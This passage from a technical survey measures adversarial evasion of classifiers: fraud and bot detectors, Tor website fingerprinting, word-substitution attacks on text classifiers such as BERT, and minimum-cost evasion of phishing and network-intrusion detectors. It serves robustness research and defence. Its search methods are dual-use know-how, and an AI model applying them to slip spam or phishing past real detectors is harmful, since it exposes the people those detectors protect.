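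Most of the earlier attacks that Kulynych and colleagues restated use hill climbing. They include attacks that replace words in a text, flip bits in a malware detector's input, or add items to a user's list of apps. Some rank changes by gradient, while others only query the model's confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search in an attack on text classifiers. Genetic attacks don't fit the scheme, because an input that combines two parents doesn't come from a single change to either.

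A defender can use the scheme to see which part of an attack to strengthen. A larger queue gives the search more chances to recover from a bad choice, and an unlimited queue with an admissible estimate guarantees that the adversarial example the search returns is minimal. The transformation graph stays the same, so the defender can compare the results directly.

### Greedy search with prices

The greedy attack by Kireev and colleagues, which they call Universal Greedy, was designed for features with very different prices. At each step it makes the change with the largest gain per unit of cost,

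(f(x′) − f(x)) / c(x, x′),

where f here is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants. The attack needs only this score, so it works on trees and neural networks alike. It keeps one input at a time and discards any that would exceed the attacker's budget.

On card-payment data, with no limit on cost, the greedy search found evasions for 68.2% of the payments, averaged over three models. A similar search that ranked changes by the resulting score per unit of cost, instead of the gain in score, found them for only 53.8%. A defender who ran only the second search would have counted at least 14% of the payments as safe when they weren't. On Twitter bots, the two searches differed by less than a percentage point.

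Keeping more inputs hardly raised the success rate, which was the same to the nearest percentage point for beams of 1, 10 and 100. Running time grew in proportion to the beam size. The equal success rates suggest that few of these evasions depended on combinations like p and q. They don't show that the evasions were low-cost, because Kireev and colleagues didn't compare costs across beam sizes.

They compared the greedy attack's costs with the minimum costs found by uniform-cost search. Against TabNet, the greedy evasions cost on average 1.03 times the minimum. The attack also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices. Across all the models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum, raised by the few very poor results mentioned earlier. If each of those cost 100 times the minimum, they could raise the average that far while making up less than 1%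 of cases.

Such extreme cases are possible because changing the card type costs 100 times as much as changing the email domain, so a single unnecessary card change can push the total cost far above the minimum. For most models, there is no proven limit on how far greedy search's result can be from the minimum, although some text classifiers have a structure that provides one.

### When the model returns only labels

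Some systems return only a decision, without a score to guide the search. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for this case. The attack makes larger and larger random changes until the label flips. It then runs a binary search between the last input that kept the original label and the first that didn't, to get close to the decision boundary. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move that doesn't flip the label back.

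The attack succeeded on more than 90% of inputs across models from decision trees to language models. But it guarantees only that its result is locally minimal, meaning that no single move back towards the original leaves a working evasion. The four-signal example shows how weak this guarantee is. The starting score is 3.2, and signals A, B, C and D cost 4, 2, 1 and 1 to remove. Removing A and B costs 6, and this evasion is locally minimal because restoring either signal gets the account caught. The true minimum is 4, for removing B, C and D.

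An attacker has to swap A for C and D to get from the first evasion to the second. Lowd and Meek's guarantee for spam filters also depended on trying swaps. Kazoom and colleagues measure distance by how much each feature influences the model, so a defender has to recompute it using how hard each feature is for the attacker to change.

### Hiding which website someone visits

In the website-fingerprinting experiment, Kulynych and colleagues had to use a method without a guarantee. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Its features were the numbers of incoming and outgoing packets in a recording and 100 points interpolated along the running total. Because of the interpolation, adding one packet can shift many features at once. The number of added packets is therefore not a norm distance between feature vectors, so the admissible heuristic from the bot experiment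 doesn't apply.

The data were 18,004 recordings of traffic over Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Half came from visits to 90 sites censored in China, the UK or Saudi Arabia, and half from 5,000 other popular sites. The classifier had to tell the two groups apart. Kulynych and colleagues attacked the 577 test recordings that the classifier had labelled as censored sites and that had fewer than 2,000 packets (1,750 on average).

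Each edge of the graph has a weight of 1 and adds one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing packets. No edge removes packets, because that would damage the page. Hill climbing added whichever packet most lowered the classifier's score, for up to 5,000 steps. It disguised all 577 recordings, in 0.8 seconds on average. It added an average of 12 dummy packets, less than 1% of a typical recording.

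BuFLO added the most packets of the four existing defences and was also the most successful. Two others, CS-BuFLO and WTF-PAD, often failed on recordings with fewer than 1,000 packets. In five cases they added fewer packets than hill climbing did, but the classifier still recognised the site. Adding packets at random evaded the classifier almost every time but took many more packets than hill climbing, so hill climbing needed fewer mostly because it chose where to put them.

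The 12 packets are an upper bound on the minimum number that must be added to fool the classifier. To prove by enumeration that a recording needs 12, a defender would have to rule out every way of adding 11 or fewer. For a recording of 1,750 packets, that means checking about 10²⁸ different recordings.

Kulynych and colleagues didn't test the disguised recordings on other classifiers, because the best fingerprinting models use deep learning and need more data. They expected results similar to those for the bot detector, where many of the basic evasions failed against other models. An observer could also run the same search, label the disguised recordings correctly and retrain on them. Since more than 99% of a typical recording is unchanged, the new classifier might well recognise the sites again. Part of BuFLO's extra overhead provides protection that the 12 packets don't, because it sends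 packets at a constant rate, which hides much of the pattern from any classifier.

The search is also difficult to use in practice, because it works on a complete recording and a real user has to send the dummy packets while the page is still loading.

### Choosing a method and estimating its gap

An exact method is the best choice whenever it finishes in time, which often depends on the model. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on what information about the model is available and what types of input features it uses.

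| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Linear model, moderate tree ensemble or small graph | exact search or solver |
| Neural network, mostly numerical features | gradient attack that keeps the input valid |
| Neural network, mostly categorical features | gradient ranking, with the real score checked |
| Only scores available, or very unequal prices | greedy search by gain per unit of cost |
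| Changes that work only in combination | beam or genetic search |
| Only labels available | boundary search, then undoing and swapping changes |

The gap between a fast attack's result and the true minimum matters more than the attack's success rate. One way to bound the gap is to compute a lower bound on the minimum for the same input. In the four-signal example with unequal costs, an attack that always takes the largest score drop finds the evasion that costs 6. The lower bound based on score drop per unit of cost is 3.2, which rounds up to 4. The defender therefore knows, without an exact search, that the attack's result is at most 1.5 times the minimum.

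When all changes count equally and an attack finds an evasion with few changes, it may be easy to check every smaller set of changes. If the attack uses three of 200 possible changes, there are 200 single changes and 19,900 pairs to test. If none of them evades the model, three is the minimum.

For longer evasions, a defender can run an exact method on a random sample and compare its costs with the fast attack's. If the fast attack finds the minimum on all of 100 random inputs, the defender can be 95% confident that it misses the minimum on fewer than about 3% of inputs like these. The largest ratio of the fast attack's cost to the minimum is worth reporting along with the average. The exact method has to finish on every sampled input, because dropping the timeouts would leave mostly easy cases.

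Without exact results, a defender can still look for signs that an attack is weak. One sign is that it does no better than random noise, in which case its failures are very poor evidence of robustness. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compares its gradient attack with random noise of the same maximum size, and the attack beat noise in most settings. One of the targets is XGBoost, which has no useful gradient, so the attack follows the gradient of a neural network trained to imitate XGBoost. Another sign of weakness is that an attack keeps finding smaller adversarial changes when given more restarts, smaller steps or a wider beam. It is encouraging when the attack stops finding smaller changes, but every run may be missing the same one.

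## Text classifiers

Sentiment, topic and spam classifiers treat each word as a discrete feature, and an attacker can often replace a word with any of several others. Long texts allow too many combinations for an exhaustive search, so most attacks on text are greedy. Greedy selection has a proven worst-case bound for a few kinds of text classifier.

### Counting the candidate texts

The attacker has a list of permitted replacements for each word, usually taken from a thesaurus or from nearby words in an embedding, which represents each word as a vector. If every replacement costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is the smallest number of words the attacker has to change.

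Suppose a linear sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The plot is slow and the acting is weak" a score of 2.0, where a score above zero means "negative". Four words in the sentence have substitutes.

| Word | Substitutes and the drop in score |
|---|---|
| plot | story 0.1 |
| slow | sluggish 0.2, unhurried 1.1 |
| acting | performance 0.4 |
| weak | feeble 0.1, thin 0.6, mild 1.0 |

Including the original words, the lists have 2, 3, 2 and 4 entries, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 candidate texts. Seven of them change one word, and none of these lowers the score by at least 2.0. Seventeen change two words, and only the one with "unhurried" and "mild" lowers the score enough, by 2.1, so the minimal adversarial example changes two words.

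The product grows quickly. Fifty words with five substitutes each give 6⁵⁰ texts, about 8 × 10³⁸. But only about 2.5 million of these change three words or fewer, which is few enough to check.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, let the attacker replace at most m words. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the most that the attacker can raise the desired label's score by replacing words only at those positions. They prove that the attacker's task, maximizing f(S) over sets of at most m positions, is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers.

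It becomes easier if f is *submodular*, meaning that a change helps less the more changes the attacker has already made. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any position i outside B,

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

Greedy selection, which always adds the position with the largest gain, then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase. For the standard proof, let V be the increase from the best m positions, and let S be the set of positions chosen so far. Adding all m of the best positions to S would raise the increase to at least V, because f never falls when the attacker may change more words. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least V − f(S), so one of them gains at least (V − f(S))/m. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to V. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ V, which is never more than V/e.

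This guarantee covers the score reached under a fixed budget of changes, not the number of changes needed to flip the label. Suppose a spam filter lets a message through only if none of six suspicious cues remains. Replacing word p removes cues 1, 2 and 3, replacing q removes 4, 5 and 6, and replacing r removes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number of cues removed is submodular. Greedy selection replaces r first and then needs both p and q, so it makes three changes, while the minimum is two (p and q). With a budget of two, greedy selection removes five of the six cues, which is above 63%, but the filter still blocks the message.

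The proof does give a weak bound on how many changes greedy selection needs. If some set of m changes achieves an increase of V, greedy selection achieves at least 99% of V after about 4.6m changes. The proof also gives a lower bound on the number of changes needed to flip the label. If m greedy changes achieve less than 63% of the required increase, no set of m changes can flip it.

Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, which applies filters to windows of neighbouring words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, every permitted replacement must raise every filter's response, and the network can't have dropout or a softmax layer. These conditions don't seem to be enough. For example, a single filter could read two words and output max(0, u + v −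 2), where replacing the first word raises u from 0 to 2 and replacing the second raises v from 0 to 2. Either replacement alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 2, so the second replacement adds more than the first. The problem disappears if each window holds one word and each word has one substitute.

The second kind is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state. The theorem covers it only if it has a single hidden unit, positive weights, and a non-decreasing, concave activation function. ReLU is not concave, and the sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

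Larger models can clearly violate the condition. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a widely used transformer, trained on film reviews. One substitution alone raised the probability of "negative" by 12% in relative terms, but the same substitution raised it by 18% after another word had been changed.

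Greedy attacks can work well without a guarantee. Lei and colleagues used gradients to choose up to five words at a time and tried combinations of their substitutes. Combined with paraphrases of whole sentences, this attack cut a convolutional spam filter's accuracy from 99.1% to 48.6%. With word changes alone, it succeeded on 45% of emails, compared with 25% for an attack that changed one word at a time. They attribute part of the difference to random dropout in the classifier, which can hide the effect of a single word.

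### Enumerating substitutions exactly

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, look for the smallest number of word substitutions that can change a classifier's prediction. Their "maximum robustness radius" is one less than this minimum, so it is the largest number of substitutions that the classifier always withstands. Finding this radius is again NP-hard for neural networks, and counting all the adversarial texts is #P-hard, which is thought to be harder.

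Their exact method builds the candidates one position at a time. It starts with the original text and, at each position, combines every text it has so far with every word on that position's list. After the last position, it has all the candidates and can pick the successful one with the fewest changes. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of positions, so their practical version keeps only the K texts for which the classifier is least confident in the correct label after each step. It also looks ahead to choose the most promising position next.

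Because the method keeps only K texts, it is a form of beam search and can discard a text that leads to the minimum. In the spam example, it handles r first and then p. Changing both removes five cues, changing only r removes four, changing only p removes three, and the unchanged text removes none. With K = 2, the method discards the text with only p changed and then needs three changes to evade the classifier. With K = 3, it keeps that text, changes q as well and finds the minimum.

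For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues run the classifier on every text that differs from the original in r words or fewer. With n words and at most v options each, there are at most about (nv)ʳ such texts, which is polynomial for a fixed r.

They did this for 200 film reviews, about 20 words long on average, with up to five substitutes per word. Assuming they used the same reviews for every r, and that all of these were correctly classified, the results give the exact minimum for most of the reviews.

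| Fewest substitutions that change the label | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% |
| More than 4, or impossible | 22% | 32.5% |

The top-K search, which could change up to a quarter of the words, fooled BERT on 65% of such reviews. Exhaustive search with up to four changes fooled it on 67.5%, so the faster top-K search probably misses few evasions.

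BERT withstood every combination of three substitutions in 61.5% of longer reviews from the film site IMDB, which averaged 215 words. Each proof took nearly two hours on average. If every word had five substitutes, there would be about 200 million texts to check, far more than BERT could plausibly classify in that time, so many words probably had fewer substitutes or none.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how often randomly substituting up to a quarter of the words causes a misclassification. With 5,000 random texts per review, the estimate has at least a 99.5% chance of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. For about 91% of the IMDB reviews, BERT still classified more than 90% of the random texts correctly. Yet the top-K search found an adversarial example for 90% of reviews, so random testing provides almost no information about the minimum.

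### Comparing search methods

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) separates the choice of lists of substitute words from the search through them, so that different searches can be compared on the same lists. The paper's own search, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a population of 60 texts. Each text randomly copies words from its own best version so far and from the best text in the population, and some words also mutate. The table shows how often each search succeeded when it could replace at most a quarter of the words with synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet. SST-2 is a set of short film reviews.

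| Search | Recurrent, IMDB | Recurrent, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 64.6% |
| Genetic | 95.5% | 73.0% | 92.9% | 78.4% |
| Particle swarm | 98.7% | 79.2% | 96.2% | 80.9% |

The choice of substitution lists affects the attack's success about as much as the choice of search method. Zang and colleagues also built lists from HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. On SST-2, these lists had about eleven substitutes per word, compared with three from WordNet, and raised the particle swarm's success rate against BERT from 80.9% to 91.2%.

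The searches also differ in how many words they change. When Yang and colleagues gave three attacks the same lists for BERT and IMDB, a greedy attack changed 8.5% of the words on average, a particle swarm 4.3% and their top-K search 2.9%. Neither of the other attacks ever succeeded with fewer changes than the top-K search on the same review.

Liu, Lu and colleagues use a local search that can add a substitution, undo one or exchange one for another. At each step, it makes the move that most improves the score. It usually needed about a tenth as many queries as population-based searches for similar or better success. They prove that if f is submodular and at least one word has more than two substitutes, the final score is at least half the best achievable. But their problem does not limit the number of changes. In the spam example, after the search has chosen r and p, adding q and exchanging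 r for q both remove all six cues, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the attack ends with three changes or two.

A defender learns much less without searching for adversarial examples. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tested a few preset edits, such as misspellings and a polite closing phrase, on a transformer spam filter with 98.75% accuracy. None turned spam into non-spam, but these edits weren't chosen to fool the filter, so their failure gives no lower bound on the size of the smallest edit that would.

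### Safe radius and certified training

Another way to get a lower bound is to work with the word vectors. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the *maximal safe radius* of a text as the distance from its vectors to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. The paper computes a lower bound on this radius by enclosing the network's output between linear functions, and an upper bound by using Monte Carlo tree search to look for real words that change the label.

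The table gives their averages for replacing a single word, as fractions of the widest distance in a 50-dimensional embedding called GloVe.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a successful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| SST reviews | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| AG News topics | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |

The gap is so large partly because La Malfa and colleagues counted the upper bound as 1 whenever the search found no substitute. If the last column gives the share of words for which it found one, the averages imply that the successful substitutes were about 0.05 away. The two bounds for vulnerable words would then be within a factor of roughly ten of each other. Part of the remaining gap exists because the lower bound also covers points between words, which no real text can reach.

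With very small embeddings, some lower bounds were larger than the whole embedding, which proves that the label would stay the same whatever the word being replaced was changed to.

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to every word at once. It encloses each word and its substitutes in a box and computes the range of outputs that the boxes allow. If the correct label scores highest across the whole range, the proof covers every combination of substitutes, however many there are. The ranges are usually too wide for a proof unless the network was trained to keep them narrow, and that training reduces accuracy. For one convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.7%.

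Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, instead train networks to have small slopes. If Mⱼ is the steepest slope of an output F with respect to input coordinate j, then changing the coordinates by δⱼ changes F by at most

Σ Mⱼ |δⱼ|.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a follow-up, also penalises curvature and adds a second-order term to this bound. The first sum is already a valid bound, so the extra term can only make the bound looser, and any benefit must come from the training.

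The 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" that Bouri and colleagues report on a topic dataset is accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, so it is only an upper bound on accuracy under a worst-case attack. They measured it only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On IMDB, their convolutional network classified 79.4% of texts correctly before the same attack and kept 92.3% of those correct under it, so its overall accuracy under attack was about 73%. The earlier method did better, with at least 76%.

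### Transformers

Linear bounds are harder to compute for transformers because their attention layers multiply two varying quantities. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y are valid linear bounds, and so is any weighted average of the two. Earlier verifiers always used the same bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets an optimiser choose the weights for each multiplication. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, the certified radius for a single word was up to 3.6 times as large as before. A larger certified radius means fewer false alarms, in which the bounds permit a label change that no input produces.

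When the attacker can change only one word and the lists are short, a defender can skip these bounds and try every substitute.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that lists can be easier than continuous regions for larger numbers of changes too, at least for a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average, which for one direction of interest is

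Σ e^(sⱼ) hⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the attention score of word j and hⱼ its value. Once the word doing the attending (the query) is fixed, sⱼ and hⱼ depend only on the word chosen at position j. The output can reach a level λ exactly when Σ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) can be zero or more, and each position can maximise its own term separately. Trying different levels of λ for each possible query word therefore gives the exact worst case without going through all the combinations. If the vectors can vary anywhere inside boxes and the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two words.

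This method doesn't find minimal adversarial examples for a whole transformer, because a transformer combines many heads over several layers. One alternative is randomised smoothing, which *CluCERT* (2025) applies to large language models used as classifiers. Smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common label. Its guarantee is statistical and holds for this vote, not for the original model.

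### Whether the substitutes keep the label

All these minimums and proofs assume that a listed substitute leaves the correct label unchanged, which is the weakest assumption in the work on text. In the sentence about the slow plot, the provable minimum is two changes, which give "The plot is unhurried and the acting is mild". Many readers would no longer call that negative, and if they are right, the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Without "unhurried" on the list, the largest possible drop is 1.7, so no evasion exists.

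Limiting substitutions to words that are close in an embedding does not reliably preserve a text's meaning. La Malfa and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" can be close together in GloVe because they occur in the same contexts. One of their successful attacks replaces "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently" in the review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre".

Zang and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 200 altered SST-2 reviews from each of several attacks. The workers gave unaltered reviews the correct label 90% of the time, but altered ones only 65.5% to 74.5% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. When the researchers loosened the word lists of a genetic attack on BERT, its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of altered reviews that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The share of reviews with a valid evasion,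 which is the product of these two rates, fell from about 49% to 47%, so the entire gain in success rate came from texts whose correct label had probably changed.

Lei and colleagues had more encouraging results, but from a much smaller test. A majority of five readers correctly labeled 80% of the altered emails and all of the altered restaurant and shop reviews. The test probably used only ten texts of each kind.

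An exact search makes this problem worse, because a word that really changes the sentiment tends to lower the score most and so appears in the minimal example. As with any transformation graph, the lower bound stays valid if the graph includes bad substitutes, but may not if legitimate ones are missing. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defences assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker can choose from, although a real attacker can use any word.

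An adversarial text must keep the original's correct label, but its exact meaning can change. For example, changing "pie" to "pizza" alters the facts of a review but not its sentiment. A defender can therefore make human judgement part of the goal test by generating evading texts in order of increasing cost, showing each one to readers, and stopping at the first that they give the same label as the original.

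## Exact measurements of phishing and intrusion detectors

Removing a suspicious link from a phishing page does not make the page legitimate, so results on detectors of phishing and network attacks largely avoid the labelling problem that weakens results on text. Two studies from 2026 applied exact methods to such detectors. One found that most phishing pages could evade four accurate models with changes that take a day or two. The other proved that two models would still catch almost every known network attack after any permitted change.

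### Phishing pages and the price of each change

Allagan and colleagues used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Mohammad and McCluskey compiled it in *Phishing Websites* (2015), mainly from archives of reported phishing and from Google searches. Each site has 30 features, coded −1 for suspicious, 0 for neutral and +1 for legitimate. The attacker can only raise these values, at the following costs.

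| Type of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links, forms, certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | traffic, age of domain | 4 | 4 | 8 |

One unit stands for a change that takes effect within a day, and four units for one that takes several weeks. A second, strict schedule keeps these values but doesn't let the attacker raise an infrastructure feature to +1, because a short campaign has no time for it. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, found that the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours from its start to its last victim, but that a small group of campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. If those campaigns ran longer than average, the strict schedule is least accurate for the most harmful attackers.

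Allagan and colleagues trained four models and sampled 300 phishing pages that all four had flagged. They used uniform-cost search with a budget of 18 units to find the minimal adversarial cost for each page and model. The table gives the results for all 30 features and the ordinary schedule. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random phishing page a more suspicious score than a random legitimate one.

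| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Median cost | Middle half of costs | Edits on the three most-edited features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 0.979 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.993 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 0.990 | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 0.995 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

The measurements are exact for this graph, but the graph includes some impossible pages. According to the value counts in *PhishingWebsites*, by Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, only 8 of the 30 features take three values. The other 22 take two, usually −1 and +1, but the search can also set them to 0, which counts as half of a full change. A decision tree trained on −1 and +1 usually splits halfway between them, at 0, so the software's choice of "less than" or "at most" may determine whether the tree treats 0 as suspicious or legitimate. These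 extra inputs can only make the detectors look weaker. They probably didn't affect the median much, since the three features that attackers edited most often all have a real middle value.

The one-way rule can have the opposite effect. Among sites whose domain registration length is coded −1, 64% are legitimate, compared with 40% of those coded +1. An attacker might therefore benefit from lowering this feature, but the graph forbids this.

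The data are also old, and 44% of the sites are phishing, a far higher share than in real traffic. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a newer collection, warns that unrealistic base rates and leakage between training and test data make results on existing phishing datasets too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the high AUCs, but whether the minimal costs would be higher or lower on current data is less clear.

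### Survival curves and unreachable pages

A median hides how costs vary between pages, so Allagan and colleagues also report a survival curve. For a budget B,

S(B) = the share of detected pages whose minimal adversarial cost is above B.

With all 30 features, an attacker with a budget of 2 fails on 22% to 28% of pages, depending on the model, and one with a budget of 4 fails on only 2% or 3%. These figures assume an attacker who always finds a minimal adversarial example. A greedy attacker limited to 50 queries did somewhat worse, by at most 8 percentage points at a budget of 2.

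Allagan and colleagues then trained the models on smaller sets of features.

| Features | Schedule | Accuracy | Median cost | Pages with no evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | ordinary | 93% to 97% | 2 | 0% |
| 7 surface features | ordinary | 86% to 87% | 1 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | ordinary | 87% to 90% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | strict | 87% to 90% | 2 | 17% to 19% for tree ensembles, 0% for logistic regression |

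In the last row, the survival curve for the tree ensembles falls to 42% at a budget of 2 and then levels off just below 20%. The search found no evasion within 18 units for these remaining pages. The strict schedule therefore made evasion much harder for about a sixth of the pages but left the typical page as easy to disguise as before.

The median in the table covers only pages that can evade detection. Including the pages that can't would leave it at 2, because 58% of all pages can evade detection for 2 units or less. But if 60% of pages couldn't evade detection, the median calculated this way could still be 2, while the median over all pages would be infinite.

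Logistic regression has no unreachable pages, even under the strict schedule. This may be partly because a linear model responds to values that no real site has. The domain's age, its DNS record and its page rank are always −1 or +1 in the data, but the strict schedule only permits changing them to 0. That change moves a linear model's score half as far as a change to the opposite value would, whereas it may not affect a tree's output at all.

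The area under the survival curve is the average cost, with each unreachable page counted as 18. Allagan and colleagues divide this area by 18 to get an overall robustness index. For the tree ensembles in the last two rows, the index rises from about 0.10 to about 0.24. Most of this increase comes from the unreachable pages, each of which counts as much as nine pages with a cost of 2, so it does not show a large improvement for every page.

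The published index also seems slightly too low. Every detected page stays detected at any budget below 1, so the index should be at least 1/18, or 0.056, but the published values for the seven surface features are between 0.042 and 0.049. The calculation probably left out the first unit of the budget, which would lower every value by up to 0.056 without changing the order of the models.

### Where the edits fall

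The last column of the results table gives a concentration index, which is the share of all edits in the pages' minimal-cost routes that fall on the three most-edited features. For gradient-boosted trees, these three features describe where the page's links point, its security certificate, and how it handles forms. Many pages have several minimal-cost routes, and the search reports only one, but choosing among them at random hardly changed the index.

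The value counts show why links and certificates matter so much. Of the sites with a −1 for links, 99% are phishing, compared with 28% of those with a 0, so a one-unit change from −1 to 0 removes one of the strongest signs of phishing in the data. For certificates, a 0 is even more suspicious than a −1: 98% of sites with a 0 are phishing, compared with only 11% of sites with a +1. The 62% of phishing pages that start at −1 therefore have to move to +1, a change of two units.

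With the eight mostly infrastructure features, the search changed the certificate first on at least 97% of pages. The certificate was the only low-cost feature left in the set, and including it cancelled most of the benefit of choosing the others. When Allagan and colleagues moved it into the semi-domain group, which tripled its cost, the median for these eight features rose from 2 to 3. With all 30 features, the median stayed at 2 because attackers could change other surface features instead. A high concentration index therefore doesn't mean that protecting the top features will stop attackers. To find out whether it will, a defender has to remove or protect those features and repeat the search.

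Allagan and colleagues conclude that the economics of features governs robustness, not the complexity of the model, but one of their own tests suggests that costs are only part of the explanation. They multiplied the cost of surface changes by up to four, making them cost as much as infrastructure changes and more than semi-domain ones. Attackers still edited the same three features most, and the median rose from 2 to 8. If attackers had chosen these features mainly for their low cost, they should have switched to others. They evidently kept using them because the model relies on them so heavily.

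### The cost-floor argument

Allagan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the four models have the same median minimal adversarial cost. Let c be the lowest cost of any single change in the graph, here 1, and suppose a share α of the detected pages can evade the classifier with one change of that cost. Then at least a share α of the pages have a minimal adversarial cost of c or less, and if α is at least one half, the median is also c or less. They conclude that no classifier can raise the corresponding part of the cost distribution above c unless the features or costs change.

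The first statement is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because α depends on the classifier. If a classifier never changes its answer after a single one-unit edit, its α is zero and the proposition is uninformative. For example, a detector that looks only at web traffic and flags every site with a value below +1 would correctly classify 70% of the sites in this dataset. Evading it costs at least 4 units, with the same features and the same schedule. It would be a poor detector, but it shows that the costs alone don't set a floor.

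The proposition doesn't explain the observed median either. With all 30 features, Allagan and colleagues put α at 0.31, so the proposition implies only that a one-unit change is enough for 31% of pages. They don't say which model this figure describes. For the eight mostly infrastructure features, they give an α of 0.28 under the ordinary schedule and 0.15 under the strict one. The two schedules have the same one-unit changes, so 0.28 and 0.15 can't both be correct for the same model and pages.

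A limit on adversarial cost that holds for every accurate classifier would have to come from the data. Suppose a change of cost c would make a phishing page identical, in all 30 features, to some legitimate site in the dataset. Any classifier that labels both correctly then has a minimal adversarial cost of at most c for that page. A classifier can escape this limit only by missing the phishing page or flagging the legitimate site. Counting such pairs would show how much accuracy a defender has to give up to raise the cost of evasion, without training a model.

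The evidence that the choice of model makes no difference comes from four models that were not trained to resist evasion. Such training can help. In work on security applications, Chen and colleagues built the attacker's costs into the training of tree ensembles and tested the result with an exact minimum-cost attacker. In one example, this improved both accuracy and robustness compared with training against equal limits on every feature. On a different phishing dataset, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports that adding attacked examples to XGBoost's training data raised its accuracy under a random-search attack, averaged over a range of budgets, from 0.37 to 0.76, while accuracy on unaltered pages fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This second result is weaker evidence because random search can miss evasions that an exact method would find.

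### Certified detection of network attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested detectors of network attacks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic. Each input is a flow, which summarizes one network connection using 82 features such as packet counts, sizes and timings. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

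The attacker can change 42 of the features, mainly those that describe what its own computer sends and when. The other 40 stay fixed, including the server's replies and the initial window sizes, which the two computers set when they connect. Each changeable feature can move up or down by at most ε on a standardised logarithmic scale. With ε = 0.2, the typical feature can grow or shrink by a factor of about 1.9, so a count of 100 packets could become about 52 to 191. With ε = 0.5, the typical factor is 5. The attacker can move all 42 features to their limits at once, so the permitted inputs form a box around the original flow.

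For a random forest and XGBoost, Zaro used the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to look for a point in the box that scores below the threshold. If the solver proved there was none, detection of that flow was *certified*. If it returned a point, Zaro ran it through the real model to check whether it evaded detection. The remaining flows were undecided, either because the solver ran out of time or the point it returned didn't evade the real model.

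| Model | Certified detection, ε = 0.2 | Certified detection, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% to 100.0% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower figure in each range counts undecided flows as evasions, and the upper figure counts them as detected. All runs together produced 55 verified evasions and 49 undecided flows. The percentages are consistent with about 5,000 flows for each model and budget. If so, "100.0%" could still include one or two flows without a proof.

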